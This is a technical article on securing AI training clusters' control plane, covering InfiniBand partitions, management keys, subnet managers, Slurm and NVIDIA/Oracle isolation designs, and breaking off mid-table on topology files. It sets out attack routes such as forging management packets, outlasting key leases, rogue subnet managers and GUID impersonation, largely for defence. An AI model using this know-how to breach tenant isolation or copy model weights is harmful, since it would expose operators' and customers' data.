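# Securing the control plane of AI clusters: how schedulers, drivers, topology services and management interfaces decide what the training fabric may do

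## What a training fabric is allowed to do and which software decides it

An AI training cluster is a group of servers that train one model together. Each server holds several accelerators, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), and the largest models need thousands of accelerators. These exchange results throughout training, so the servers are connected by a very fast internal network called the data fabric. Separate software, called the control plane, decides which machines may join the fabric, which other machines they may reach and whose memory they may read or write. An attacker who changes the control plane's settings can change what the fabric permits without breaking into a switch, and an administrator can make the same change by mistake.

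The training traffic is worth protecting because someone who could read all of it would have the model. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lists what accelerators exchange during training: the model's parameters, the gradients (the corrections that training computes for those parameters), the optimizer's internal state and the intermediate activations. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, the parameters take up 200 gigabytes.

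An example cluster has 128 servers, each with 8 network adapters (the cards that connect a server to the fabric), or 1,024 adapters in all. Several tenants share the cluster. A tenant is a customer or team that the operator should isolate from the others. Tenant A rents 8 servers and so holds 64 adapters.

### Three networks and three planes

A server in an AI training cluster connects to three networks, which Oracle distinguishes by purpose in its published account of how it secures the GPU clusters it rents out. The front-end network leads to storage, other cloud services and sometimes the Internet. The back-end network connects the servers to one another and carries the training traffic by remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network adapter reads or writes another machine's memory without involving that machine's operating system. The accelerator interconnect, such as NVIDIA's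 NVLink, spans only one server or a few and lets accelerators load from and store to each other's memory.

Operators build the back-end network with either InfiniBand or RDMA over Converged Ethernet (RoCE). InfiniBand has RDMA built in, and a central controller manages the fabric. RoCE carries RDMA traffic over Ethernet switches.

Isolating a tenant on one network does not isolate it on the others. NVIDIA's *Network Isolation* describes this for NVIDIA Infra Controller (NICo), software that prepares servers and assigns them to tenants. Each network has its own unit of permission and its own enforcement, and the operator has to configure and verify isolation on each network separately.

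| Network | Unit of permission | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Front-end (Ethernet) | Virtual private cloud, a tenant's private address space | A data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor, in each server |
| Back-end (InfiniBand) | Partition, a group of ports that may communicate | Membership lists in the fabric controller, which end up in adapters and switches |
| Accelerator interconnect (NVLink) | Logical partition of GPUs | NVLink's own management services |

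A server can therefore sit in the right private cloud on Ethernet and in the wrong partition on InfiniBand.

Engineers also divide a network by function. *SDN* (Haleplidis, 2015), a terminology for centrally programmed networks, describes a control plane that decides how devices should handle packets and sends them instructions. The forwarding plane, more often called the data plane, follows those instructions to forward, drop or change packets. The management plane monitors, configures and maintains the devices. As a rule of thumb, the control plane acts within milliseconds and can lose much of its state at a reboot, while the management plane acts over minutes, hours or days and its settings persist.

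The line between the control and management planes blurs when a central controller runs the network, as Haleplidis acknowledges, and this happens in GPU clusters. On InfiniBand, the central controller is the subnet manager (SM), which does control work: it discovers devices, assigns addresses and programs routes and partitions. Administrators reach it through NVIDIA's Unified Fabric Manager (UFM), which looks like a management tool, but editing a partition in UFM sets a new rule for the fabric. For security, it is more useful to classify software by whether it can change what the fabric permits. By that test, provisioning systems belong to the control plane. The management plane matters because its logins give access to these control systems.

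A control plane does not always have its own network. On Oracle's RoCE clusters, the systems that admit servers are separate from the back-end network. But on InfiniBand, the subnet manager has to communicate with the adapters over the fabric it manages, so it shares the same wires as tenants' servers.

### How RDMA moves data past the operating system

In ordinary networking, the operating system handles every message. It copies the data from the application into its own buffer and sends it, and the receiving operating system does the reverse. With RDMA, the operating system only establishes the channel. The applications then exchange data without involving the operating system, as NVIDIA's *RDMA-aware Networks Programming Guide* explains.

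An application first registers a region of memory with its adapter. The kernel, the core of the operating system, pins that memory at a fixed physical address, and the adapter records its location and what access the application allows. Registration produces two numbers: a local key (L_Key), which the application's own requests carry, and a remote key (R_Key), which requests from other machines must carry.

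The application also creates a queue pair, with one queue for outgoing work and one for incoming. A queue pair is roughly equivalent to a socket in ordinary networking, and each side needs one. Inside the adapter, each queue pair and memory key belongs to a protection domain, and a remote key works only through a queue pair in the same domain.

One side can now write into the other's memory if it knows the address. *Deploying RDMA for Distributed Inference and Training at Scale* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence that ByteDance uses for large messages. The sender first asks the receiver for a destination address and a remote key, which takes one round trip. It then writes the data into the receiver's memory in fragments. The last write carries a notification, because plain RDMA reads and writes give the remote machine no sign that they have happened. Software at both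 ends still has to allocate the buffers, register them and set the permissions.

Transfers can now bypass the sending CPU as well. In the design that *SigmaTrace* (2026) illustrates, GPU threads write the transfer request and trigger the adapter.

Bypassing the operating system makes transfers fast, but *RoCE BALBOA* (Heer, Ramhorst and colleagues, 2025) points out that it also bypasses every security feature there. A firewall in the server's operating system cannot filter the transfer, and an audit log there does not record it. Only the checks in adapters and switches remain. According to NVIDIA's security overview for InfiniBand, the remote-key check is part of the adapter's silicon, and an attacker cannot turn it off even with root (full administrator rights) on the server.

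That check is sturdy, but the same overview says that InfiniBand's keys are only access tokens and take no part in cryptographic operations. An NVIDIA post promoting its one-click security profiles describes tenants on the fabric as "cryptographically and logically separated", but the overview is the more reliable source on partitions. Protection looks weaker on RoCE. Heer and colleagues point out that the protocol has no direct support for encryption, and they cite earlier work in which researchers hijacked existing RDMA connections despite the remote keys and packet sequence numbers. Security therefore depends heavily on whether an outsider's packets can reach the adapter, which the control plane determines.

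### From tenant A's job to its first transfer

Five pieces of software act between the moment tenant A submits a job and the moment data moves, and each writes its own permission. On a cluster with one shared scheduler, the scheduler acts first. In bare-metal rental, where tenants get whole physical servers, the provider's provisioning system acts first. NVIDIA's *Scope and Boundaries* says that NICo assigns servers to the tenant, and someone else then builds a cluster on them and installs a scheduler. That scheduler can choose only among the 8 servers A already holds, so the provisioning system has already made the choice that matters for isolation.

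Suppose that the scheduler is Slurm. A central daemon, slurmctld, keeps the queue and allocates servers, and a daemon on each server, slurmd, starts the work. SchedMD, the company behind Slurm, compares slurmd to a remote shell. The request to start a job step comes from the user's own command and not directly from slurmctld, so each server needs proof that the central daemon agreed. The proof is a credential with a digital signature, which authorises the step to run on particular servers. This is the first permission. Only slurmctld should be able to write it, though a Slurm administrator can change the settings and state behind it. It governs where A's processes may start and in most cases leaves the fabric as it was, since SchedMD notes that most Ethernet and InfiniBand systems need no plugin for the interconnect. Two jobs that Slurm has placed on separate servers can still reach each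 other if the fabric lets them. (Slurm also has "partitions", but these are queues of servers and have nothing to do with InfiniBand's.)

The provisioning system writes the second permission, the record that these 8 servers are A's. NVIDIA's *Configuring InfiniBand Partitions* shows how NICo stores it. Each server has one interface per InfiniBand port, each interface points to one partition, and each partition corresponds to one partition key in the fabric. Tenant A may use an API to create partitions and attach its own interfaces to them. NICo checks that the partition exists and belongs to A before it stores the request. Only the operator decides which UFM server NICo connects to and which range of partition keys NICo may assign. NICo's login for UFM is kept in a separate secrets store.

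So far nothing has changed on the wire. The third permission is membership in the partition, which the fabric controller writes. Every 60 seconds by default, a background task in NICo compares its records with the actual state in UFM and tells UFM to add any of A's 64 adapters that are missing. UFM recognises each adapter by its 64-bit identifier (GUID). The subnet manager then writes the partition key (P_Key), which marks the group's packets, into the adapter and, if the operator has enabled this, into the adjacent switch port. Devices accept such a change only from a sender with their management key (M_Key). A's programs can choose among the partitions already in their adapter's table but cannot add one. Only the subnet manager is supposed to write these keys, but it acts on what UFM contains, which both NICo's service account and any human administrator of UFM can change.

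Oracle follows the same pattern on InfiniBand, where its cloud control plane sends GUIDs and partition keys to the subnet manager. On its RoCE clusters, a server cannot access the back-end network until it authenticates through 802.1X, a standard for admitting devices to a switch port. The switch port then receives the settings for the cluster to which the control plane has assigned the server.

According to NVIDIA's *Networking Integrations*, NICo normally keeps A's operating system from starting until the actual membership matches the record. When A gives a server back, NICo waits until the server has left every partition before reporting it as deleted. This wait is meant to prevent a "ghost instance", a server that the tenant believes is gone but that can still exchange traffic with the tenant's other machines. If the removal stalls, a health alert keeps the server from going to anyone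 else.

The driver comes fourth. A process can use RDMA only if it can open a special device file and, according to the libibverbs documentation, has permission to lock enough memory. The process uses that file to have the kernel create queue pairs and register memory, and the kernel keeps each process away from the others' resources. To transfer data, the program writes directly to the adapter's registers without calling the kernel, according to *Userspace verbs access* in the Linux kernel documentation. Whoever has root on the server sets the permission on the device file. On bare metal that is tenant A, so the permission can protect A's users from one another but cannot protect other tenants from A.

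The last permission is the remote key, which A's own program creates when it registers a buffer and then passes to a program on another of A's servers. Once that second program writes its first block of gradients, no controller takes part in the transfer.

### What one wrong entry permits

A group of *n* adapters that may all reach each other contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. For tenant A's 64 adapters, that is 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016. The cluster of 1,024 adapters has 523,776 possible pairs, so tenant A's partition permits about 0.4 per cent of them.

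Suppose somebody mistakenly adds the 64 adapters of another tenant, B, to A's partition. InfiniBand partitions have full members, which may exchange packets with every member, and limited members, which may exchange them only with full members. If the new adapters join as full members, each of A's adapters can exchange packets with each of B's. That creates 64 × 64 = 4,096 cross-tenant pairs, twice as many as A needed for its own work. Adding just one wrong server, with eight adapters, would create 8 × 64 = 512 such pairs, and adding one wrong adapter would create 64.

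Every switch behaves as configured throughout, finding each packet's partition key in its table and forwarding the packet. Switches report packets whose keys do not match, but here every key matches, so an alarm that depends on those reports does not go off.

Comparing the actual state with the intended state can find the error. NICo counts the servers that belong to partitions no tenant's configuration asks for, and NVIDIA advises investigating "immediately" if the count rises above zero. If an administrator created the wrong entry by editing UFM directly, NICo's background task should remove it at the next pass. In a minute, however, one adapter could move about 686 gigabytes, more than three copies of the 200-gigabyte model. This assumes that it sustains 91.5 gigabits per second, the rate measured on a 100-gigabit link in *MTRDMA* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

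If someone has entered B's servers as A's in NICo's own records, the comparison does not detect the error. If an administrator then removes the bad entry from UFM by hand, the background task restores it. This error has to come from the operator's side, because NICo's ownership check stops tenant B from attaching itself to A's partition through the tenant interface.

Permitting a pair lets A and B exchange packets, but B would still need a working queue pair and a valid remote key to read A's memory. The 4,096 permitted pairs are therefore protected by one check fewer, and Heer and colleagues call the RoCE version of the remaining check insufficient.

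### Kinds of misuse and where they start

Misuse of the control plane is easiest to define by its result, because the same edit can help a thief, a saboteur or nobody. One result is that someone reads or alters another tenant's data, such as model parameters or gradients. RDMA does not alert the victim's operating system in either case. Another is that data leaves the cluster. Once tenant B's server holds a copy of tenant A's model, the copy can leave over B's front-end network, and reach the Internet if B has access to it. Connecting machines that should be separate is also misuse, even if no data has crossed between them, because A has already lost the isolation it was promised.

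The remaining result is a job that slows down or stops, and causing it takes much less access. Removing one adapter from A's partition deletes only 63 of the 2,016 pairs. But a training step can depend on its slowest exchange, as Huang and colleagues note about ByteDance's systems, so one missing adapter may hold up the other 63.

A neighbour that shares an adapter with its victim can do similar damage without any permission it shouldn't have. Wang and colleagues had one tenant create 100 queue pairs on a shared adapter. The other tenant's throughput fell from 91.5 to 3.3 gigabits per second, even though the link was carrying only about 38 of its 100. The first tenant's connection records had pushed the victim's out of the adapter's small on-chip memory. The kernel handled the creation of every queue pair, but it doesn't track how much of that memory each tenant uses. *Noisy Neighbor* (2025)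 reports the same type of attack between containers, which are isolated groups of processes on one server. Tenant A rents whole servers and shares no adapter with another tenant, so its exposure to this attack comes from its own users.

An attacker can achieve these results from three starting points. The first is a tenant with root on its own server. Oracle assumes such tenants from the outset and observes that InfiniBand's designers planned for many users but not hostile ones. The tenant controls the driver and remote keys on its own machines and can send the adapter anything, including imitations of the controller's messages. It has no authorized way to write partition membership outside its allocation. NVIDIA's *Network Isolation* also puts the management networks out of the tenant's reach, along with the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that administers the server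 even when the server is off. An attacker who starts here has to defeat a check in an adapter, a switch or the subnet manager.

An outsider with a stolen operator account has no check to defeat, because the fabric carries out changes that arrive through the proper interface with valid credentials. With a UFM login, the thief can rewrite partition memberships directly, though NICo will undo edits to the partitions it manages at its next pass. With an operator's account on NICo, the thief may be able to change the intended state itself, and the background task then works to keep the thief's version in place. A stolen tenant account gives far less access, because the ownership check confines it to what that tenant already owns.

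The most common starting point may well be an honest mistake, though nobody seems to have published a count. NVIDIA warns in its post on security profiles that even a minor error in tenant isolation can expose proprietary data or disrupt large workloads, and says that operators underuse the protections InfiniBand already has. NVIDIA is promoting a remedy in that post and names no incident, so the warning deserves some skepticism. But an administrator who mistakenly puts B's servers into A's partition creates the same 4,096 pairs as a thief would, though unlike a thief, the administrator has no reason to hide the change or restore it after someone corrects it.

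## Protecting the InfiniBand subnet manager and its keys

Tenant A's isolation on InfiniBand depends on the subnet manager, the program that writes partition tables into every adapter and switch. An attacker who replaced the manager, or sent instructions that devices accept as the manager's, could connect A's 64 adapters to anyone's. InfiniBand has keys and filters to prevent both attacks, but most are optional and several are off by default.

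### How the subnet manager configures a fabric

When a fabric starts up, its switches have no forwarding tables and its ports have no addresses, so ordinary packets can't be delivered. The subnet manager's management packets (SMPs) can still travel because each one can list the switch ports it should leave by. Schmitt (2019) describes this directed routing in *A Framework for Cyber Vulnerability Assessments of InfiniBand Networks*, a US Air Force thesis that also tested attacks on a small fabric. The manager finds the nearest switch, then whatever is connected to that switch, and so on until it has mapped the whole fabric. It gives each adapter port and each switch a 16-bit address, the local identifier (LID), calculates paths between the addresses and writes a forwarding table into every switch.

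A small agent in each device carries out these instructions. NVIDIA's *Security in InfiniBand* says that when a new server is connected, the manager first sets the attributes of the switch port and the adapter, then assigns the adapter's LID, and then writes its partition memberships. After that, the manager sweeps the fabric for changes such as reboots and failed links, every 10 seconds by default according to the *Subnet Manager Tab* page of NVIDIA's UFM manual. Between sweeps, devices can report trouble by sending the manager an alert called a trap.

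The subnet manager shares the fabric with tenants because, as Oracle notes, the InfiniBand specification requires it, although each switch also has a separate management connection for administrators. Subnet management packets (SMPs) have their own queue pair, number 0, and their own virtual lane (a reserved share of each link), so they do not wait behind training traffic. But they travel over the same links as tenant traffic, so SMPs forged by a tenant can reach the same agents as the manager's.

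### How two partition keys match

A P_Key has 16 bits. The lower 15 identify the partition, and the top bit is 1 for full members and 0 for limited members. Two keys match if their lower 15 bits are equal and at least one of the top bits is 1. In partition 5, for example, full members hold the key 0x8005 and limited members hold 0x0005. A packet from one limited member to another fails the check, even though both belong to partition 5.

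NVIDIA illustrates the rule with four adapters. Adapter 1 is a full member of partition 1, and adapters 2 and 3 are limited members. Adapters 3 and 4 are full members of partition 2. All four are also limited members of the default partition, which includes every device so that the manager's services can reach them all.

| Pair of adapters | Partition in common, besides the default | Memberships | Can they communicate? |
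|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | Full, limited | Yes |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | Full, limited | Yes |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | Limited, limited | No |
| 3 and 4 | 2 | Full, full | Yes |
| 1 and 4 | None | – | No |
| 2 and 4 | None | – | No |

NVIDIA adds that adapters 2 and 3 "can only receive messages" in partition 1. This wording is imprecise, because under NVIDIA's own rule a limited member can also send to a full member. Otherwise, a server with limited membership could not query the subnet manager's services.

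Adapter 3 deserves an auditor's attention because it belongs to both partitions. The check applies to each packet separately, so a program on adapter 3's server can receive data in partition 1 and send it on in partition 2.

Los Alamos National Laboratory tested a layout of this kind when it wanted to merge two unclassified networks and save on hardware. *L M N O P Keys* (Coulter, 2014) describes a cluster with two groups of four compute servers, each group in its own partition, and four I/O servers that connected to outside file systems and were full members of both partitions. The subnet manager returned a path between two compute servers in the same partition but none between servers in different partitions. This is limited evidence of isolation because it tests the manager's directory, not whether adapters and switches drop packets sent without a path lookup. The I/O servers also remained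 a bridge between the two groups.

Lee, Kim and Yousif write in *Security Enhancement in InfiniBand Architecture* that the receiving adapter must check P_Keys, but that the specification made checking at the switch optional. They simulated an attack on a 16-node fabric without switch checks. The attacker flooded the fabric with packets carrying random partition keys, which the destinations rejected only after the packets had crossed the network. High-priority traffic normally waited about 5 microseconds to enter the fabric. One attacker added as much as 50 microseconds, and several attackers raised the average wait to about 100 microseconds. Checking at the first switch would stop these packets before they take up capacity, and would add a second check outside the tenant's server. According to OpenIB's *opensm*, the open-source manager OpenSM, on which UFM's manager is based, now has switches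 check in both directions by default.

### Why servers should be limited members of the default partition

Every server belongs to the default partition, so its membership type there matters more than any tenant partition. If all 1,024 adapters in the example cluster are full members, all 523,776 pairs may communicate through the default partition, however well tenant A's own partition is configured. If the adapters are limited members and the manager is a full member, the default partition lets each adapter communicate with the manager but not with other adapters.

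NVIDIA's *Partitioning* manual page says that UFM by default adds all adapter ports to the default partition with full membership. This suits a cluster with a single owner but is unsafe for a shared one. NVIDIA's *Practical Guidelines* tells operators to change the membership to limited.

If OpenSM's partition file exists but has no rule for the default partition, servers become limited members of that partition. If the file is missing or OpenSM cannot read it, every port becomes a full member. A lost file or a wrong file permission can therefore let every port on the fabric communicate with every other, and training would continue as usual. Operators should also check which other devices are full members, because a limited member can communicate with any of them. UFM gives full membership to switches, routers and gateways as well as the subnet manager.

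### What the management key protects

Partitions do not restrict SMPs. NVIDIA says that devices check the P_Key on all InfiniBand packets except these, so a server could send SMPs whatever partitions it was in. This explanation is more exact than Oracle's, which attributes the danger to every server's membership of the default partition. The M_Key, a 64-bit number that the manager stores in each adapter port and each switch, prevents an unauthorized sender's SMP from changing a device. A device that refuses a change because the SMP lacks the right key can also send the manager a trap.

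Los Alamos turned on M_Keys to fix a security problem created by a library that sped up group communication. The library needed ordinary users to be able to send management datagrams, so the administrators had to open the device files to everyone. According to Coulter, users could then flood the subnet manager, disable ports (including the manager's own) or start a rogue manager.

How much the key protects depends on a setting called the protection level. Foraker (2012), in *opensm/man/opensm.8.in*, documents the levels for OpenSM.

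| Level | Reading a device's configuration without the key | Changing it without the key |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Allowed, and the reply includes the key | Refused |
| 1 | Allowed, but the reply shows the key as zero | Refused |
| 2 and 3 | Refused | Refused |

Level 0 prevents accidents but not attacks, because anyone who can query the device can learn the key and use it. NVIDIA recommends level 2, but diagnostic tools then stop working unless they have the key, so administrators make copies of it. The Los Alamos slides show the key in a tool's configuration file. NVIDIA's *IBUtils2 Utility Documentation* describes a diagnostic program that loads a file listing every device and its key in readable form. Anyone who can read that file can configure the fabric from any server that can send SMPs.

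**The lease period** lets a subnet recover when its manager fails and the keys are lost with it. When a device receives a request without the required key, it sends a trap and starts a countdown. The countdown stops if the manager responds with the right key or makes its next sweep. If the countdown reaches zero, the device falls back to level 0, where a replacement manager can read the key and take over, but so can anyone else who can send the device an SMP. An attacker can therefore get past even an unguessable key by keeping the manager from responding for long enough.

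A lease of 0 never expires, which closes that gap but means a replacement manager cannot recover a lost key over the fabric. NVIDIA recommends a 60-second lease. With a sweep every 10 seconds, a healthy manager has about six chances to stop each countdown, in line with Foraker's advice to set the lease to a few multiples of the sweep interval. Recovering from a lost key takes longer than one lease because the new manager has to work outward one level of switches at a time. If the farthest adapter is four hops away, recovery may take four to five minutes.

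Los Alamos configured a much longer lease of 604,800 seconds, or one week, but a device on the fabric reported 14,976 seconds, a little over four hours. The value probably overflowed a 16-bit field, since NVIDIA's manual gives the range as 0 to 65,535, and subtracting 65,536 nine times from 604,800 leaves exactly 14,976. The configuration file still showed one week, so the laboratory could discover the shorter lease only by querying the device.

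### One shared key or one per device

OpenSM originally supported a single M_Key for the whole fabric. Oracle's earlier InfiniBand switches held a list of up to 10 secret M_Keys, one of which was current. If a tenant rents 64 of the 1,024 adapters in a cluster with a shared key, each of those 64 holds the key that also configures the other 960 adapters and all the switches. The adapter's hardware is supposed to keep the key secret, but a single failure on any device exposes every adapter and switch that uses it.

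With one key per port, a key leaked from one adapter works only on that adapter. NVIDIA's *Security Features* explains that UFM's manager produces each key by hashing a secret number, the seed, together with the port's GUID. GUIDs are not secret, so anyone who obtains the seed can calculate every key on the fabric. The seed should therefore be random and protected as carefully as a shared key.

Guessing a random key is hopeless. There are 2^64 possible keys, about 1.84 × 10^19. At a million guesses a second, trying them all would take 1.84 × 10^13 seconds, or about 585,000 years, and finding the right one would take half that on average. Each wrong guess can also trigger a trap. (The log gives a poor idea of the volume, however. UFM's manager records only the 1st, 2nd, 5th, 10th, 20th and so on of a run of identical violations, so if that pattern continues, a million of them leave about 20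 lines.)

This calculation holds only for a random key that stays secret. The Los Alamos slides show the M_Key and two other keys all set to 3, though Coulter may have simplified the values for the talk. In practice, an attacker would look for a key that somebody had disclosed or reused, or wait for a lease to expire. Lee and colleagues point out that keys can also be disclosed in transit, because packets carry them as plain text. An eavesdropper would need access to a link or a switch, since the fabric delivers each packet only along its own route. Lee and colleagues proposed turning an existing 32-bit checksum in each packet into a cryptographic tag that proves who sent it.

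Rotating the keys limits how long a stolen one works. UFM can replace them at a set interval, and NVIDIA recommends 24 hours. Each update uses fresh random data, so an old seed becomes useless. But the new keys go into the same files as the old ones, so rotation does not stop an intruder who can still read the manager's disk. Rotation also works only on devices that can hold two keys at once. Older devices keep their keys indefinitely, so an operator who turns rotation on should list the devices it skips.

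### How a rogue manager could take over

InfiniBand allows several subnet managers on a fabric so that a standby can step in if the active one fails. An attacker can exploit this with a rogue manager that either takes over as the active manager or bypasses the real one and configures devices directly.

The handover goes to the manager with the highest priority, from 0 to 15, or to the one with the lower GUID if there is a tie. OpenSM's default priority is 0, so any manager with a higher priority outranks it unless the operator changes the default. UFM runs at 15, so another manager can outrank it only by winning a tie, but an attacker with root may be able to do that by changing an adapter's GUID. Priority is therefore a weak defence by itself. The SM_Key is stronger, because two managers must share it before one hands over to the other. The key should be random, but UFM's documented default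 is 1. An operator can also give the manager a list of the GUIDs that may run a subnet manager, and it then ignores requests from any others. An attacker who can change an adapter's GUID to one on the list may get past this check too.

None of these settings matters on the second route, because an adapter that receives an SMP checks the M_Key and does not consult the real manager. Schmitt demonstrated this on a test fabric of a few Linux servers and one switch. Schmitt cut off the real manager with a standard diagnostic tool, and a standby copy of OpenSM became the active manager after at least 10 seconds. The list of allowed managers would not have helped, because the manager that enforces it was cut off. On a fabric with M_Keys, cutting off the manager would have required the switch's key. Schmitt found very little published about confirmed attacks on InfiniBand networks, though few people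 seem to have been looking for them in 2019.

The most direct defence is to stop tenants' servers from sending SMPs. NVIDIA calls this the SMP firewall or SMP blocker. The adapter's firmware blocks SMPs to and from the server's operating system, even when the manager is down and leases are running out. NVIDIA recommends it for every server that does not run a subnet manager. A tenant with root could turn it off, so on rented servers the operator must also enable Secure Host, which locks the setting.

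### Keeping the manager responsive

The firewall cannot block all traffic to the subnet manager, because servers need its companion service, the subnet administrator (SA), to look up paths and join multicast groups. These requests arrive on queue pair 1, which the SMP firewall does not cover, and thousands of servers can send them at once. A flood of requests could overload the machine that also handles M_Key traps, so limiting the request rate helps protect the keys as well as the service.

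NVIDIA's *MAD Limiter* describes a rate limit that drops excess management datagrams at the subnet manager's adapter. It sets one ceiling for the whole fabric and one for each sender, and it allows short bursts. The limit requires a ConnectX-7 adapter and is off by default. The documented version does not report which sender exceeded the limit, so operators have to find an attacker by other means.

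Schmitt flooded a fabric with about 582,000 packets a second from ten simultaneous senders on two servers and saw no major packet loss. But the target was an ordinary server, so the result is weak evidence of how a subnet manager would handle a flood.

UFM can also restrict what the SA does for servers that do not hold its key. This "enhanced trust model", which is off by default too, permits only a short list of requests and caps how many multicast groups, services and alerts each port may register.

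### What the defaults leave open

The next table compares defaults in the UFM and OpenSM manuals with what NVIDIA recommends for a secured fabric.

| Setting | Documented default | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Servers in the default partition | Full members | Limited members |
| M_Key | 0, which turns it off | One per port, from a random seed |
| M_Key protection level | 0 | 2 |
| M_Key lease | 0 (never expires) | 60 seconds |
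| SM_Key | 1 | Random |
| Management rate limit | Off | On |
| SA enhanced trust model | Off | On |

Turning on per-port M_Keys corrects three of these rows, because UFM's manager then chooses a random seed if the operator gave none, raises a protection level of 0 to 2 and replaces a lease of 0 with 60 seconds. The setting has to be in UFM's own configuration file, because UFM may overwrite OpenSM's file when it starts. NVIDIA warns administrators to turn per-port keys off before they uninstall UFM, because a fresh installation may otherwise be unable to manage the fabric.

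NVIDIA's security profiles for UFM set many of these values together. The Bare Metal Cloud profile provides isolation by partition, while NVIDIA lists the management keys, the random SM_Key and the rate limit under Secured Bare Metal Cloud. An operator who chooses Bare Metal Cloud for a cluster whose tenants have root access may overestimate its protection.

UFM can also check its own settings. In the sample output in NVIDIA's *IB Security Verification REST API*, protection level 0 is an error, while a disabled rate limiter and a full member of the default partition are only warnings. By default, the check reports only errors and skips partitions. A default run can therefore come back clean even when every server can reach every other, so administrators should also request warnings and the partition test.

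### Oracle's design for tenants with root

Oracle has published the most complete account of these defences working together. It covers clusters of NVIDIA GB200 servers that Oracle rents to tenants with root access. Before a tenant receives a server, Oracle turns on the SMP firewall in the server's adapters and locks the setting with a private key. The adapters accept only signed firmware, so the tenant cannot install a version without the firewall.

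Each cluster that a tenant creates has its own P_Key, and each of its adapters is a full member of that partition and a limited member of the default one. Both the adapter and its switch check the P_Key of every data packet, and the switch does so in each direction. When a switch drops a packet with the wrong P_Key, the resulting trap alerts Oracle's staff. Oracle's cloud control plane regularly compares its records with the subnet manager's, and it removes a server's GUIDs from the partition when the tenant gives the server back. A static map of the fabric guards against adapters that present another adapter's GUID.

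According to Oracle, most InfiniBand installations use one management key for the whole fabric. Oracle's subnet manager gives every switch and adapter a different key and replaces all the keys daily. It runs at the highest priority and hands over control only to another manager with the correct SM_Key. Rate limits protect it from being flooded. Sensitive subnet administration (SA) requests must carry a separate key, which Oracle also rotates, and a request with the wrong key triggers a security review.

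In most cases, if one layer fails, another still limits the damage. If tenant A found a way around the SMP firewall, it would still need a 64-bit key for each device it wanted to change. If one device's key leaked, an attacker could alter only that device, and only until the next rotation. If the manager went down, leases might expire, but the firewall would still keep tenants' SMPs off the fabric. The layers share one weak point, the manager's server, which holds all the keys and the partition lists, so an intruder there would not need to guess a key or forge a packet.

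Oracle says it tested the design in its own laboratory and mentions no outside test, so the evidence suggests that the design is sound but doesn't prove that it works. The design follows from NVIDIA's documented rules, and an operator can confirm most of the settings by querying devices.

### The keys for SHARP and other services

An M_Key covers only the subnet manager's packets. Other management functions use other classes of datagram, each with its own key and setting, and a port whose key for a class is zero has no protection in that class. NVIDIA's diagnostic tools use the VS_Key, congestion control uses the CC_Key, and performance counters use the PM_Key. The N2N_Key protects messages that devices send one another directly, such as reports of a failed link. UFM can issue most of these keys separately for each port and rotate them along with the M_Keys.

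SHARP (Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation and Reduction Protocol) needs more attention in a training cluster. During training, servers constantly add up their gradients, and SHARP does part of that addition inside the switches to reduce traffic. The switches therefore process tenants' data as well as forwarding it. A program called the aggregation manager decides which switches add up what for which job. Its instructions carry the AM_Key, and messages between the participating devices carry a separate key that the manager issues for each job. Someone who could forge these instructions or messages might be able to disrupt a job or corrupt its sums, though there seems to be no published account of such an attack.

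Enabling the AM_Key also enables random job keys. But the whole fabric shares one AM_Key, and UFM automatically rotates only per-port keys, so the operator has to arrange to replace the AM_Key separately. The SA also publishes a record advertising the aggregation manager, and the Service_Key prevents other programs from publishing a false record under the same name.

### When a partition becomes a tenant boundary

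Oracle appears to have taken opposite positions on whether partitions protect a fabric. Oracle's *InfiniBand Security*, an undated guide for its older servers, warns that "partitioning does not protect an InfiniBand fabric" and only isolates traffic between virtual machines on a host. It adds that a fabric is only as secure as its least secure host. In its cloud, however, Oracle now uses partitions to separate customers who have root access to whole servers. In its database systems, Oracle took an intermediate approach, giving each cluster of virtual machines its own partition so that nodes in different clusters could not communicate.

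The older guide and the cloud design use the same matching rule for P_Keys but differ in who can rewrite the partition tables. On a fabric without M_Keys or an SMP firewall, anyone with root on any server can send configuration packets that change the partitions, so the older guide was right about such a fabric. In the cloud design, a tenant with root cannot send those packets, does not have the keys they would need and cannot replace the firmware that blocks them. Oracle does not discuss its earlier warning, so this explanation of the difference is an inference, but it fits both documents.

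An assessor who is told that each tenant has its own partition should ask who besides the subnet manager can write partition tables. On tenant A's fabric, the assessor should check that servers are limited members of the default partition, that every device has a secret M_Key at level 2, and that tenants can't send SMPs or unlock the setting that blocks SMPs.

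## Verifying device identity and topology

Even if only the subnet manager can write partition tables, it must still identify the adapter it is writing to. The list for tenant A's partition holds 64 GUIDs, and the manager finds the matching adapters by querying every device on the fabric for its GUID. An adapter that reports another adapter's GUID can therefore receive the other adapter's permissions. The attacker doesn't need to steal an M_Key, because the real subnet manager makes the change.

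### How an adapter can take another adapter's identity

NVIDIA's security overview is inconsistent about how trustworthy GUIDs are. It first says that the hardware maintains them, which helps prevent impersonation. Later it says that they sit in the device's flash memory and warns that an untrusted adapter may report a false one. The warning is correct, since Oracle found that a tenant with root access to an adapter can change its GUID.

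Suppose tenant B gives one of its adapters the same GUID as one of tenant A's. If A's adapter is online, the manager detects the duplicate but cannot determine which adapter is genuine, so it leaves both unconfigured. B gains no access, but A loses an adapter, which may stall A's other 63. In a cluster of 16 tenants with 8 servers each, B could disable one adapter of every other tenant by giving up 15 of its own 64. B would first have to learn the victims' GUIDs, and Oracle's key for sensitive SA requests makes that harder.

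If A's adapter is offline, perhaps because its server is under repair, there is no duplicate to detect. The manager finds a GUID from A's list at a new port, just as it would if A's adapter had been moved there. B's adapter could then join A's partition and exchange packets with A's remaining 63 adapters. This is an inference from how membership works, since neither Oracle nor NVIDIA reports such a case. NICo's comparison of its records with UFM's would probably miss the substitution, because both would show the correct 64 GUIDs.

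NVIDIA warns that a compromised adapter may also identify itself as a switch, giving the manager a false picture of the fabric. NVIDIA doesn't spell out the consequences, but the manager might plan routes through the false switch. The adapter might also gain permission to exchange packets with every other adapter on the fabric, because UFM makes switches full members of the default partition. Signed adapter firmware should make this impersonation harder.

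### The static topology file

To tell a genuine adapter from an impostor, a subnet manager needs information that does not come from the adapters. NVIDIA's subnet manager can read this information from a static topology file in which the operator describes every cable.

| Field | What it records | What the manager can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Switch GUID | The switch at one end of the cable | An unexpected switch |
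| Port | The port number on that switch | A device in the wrong place |
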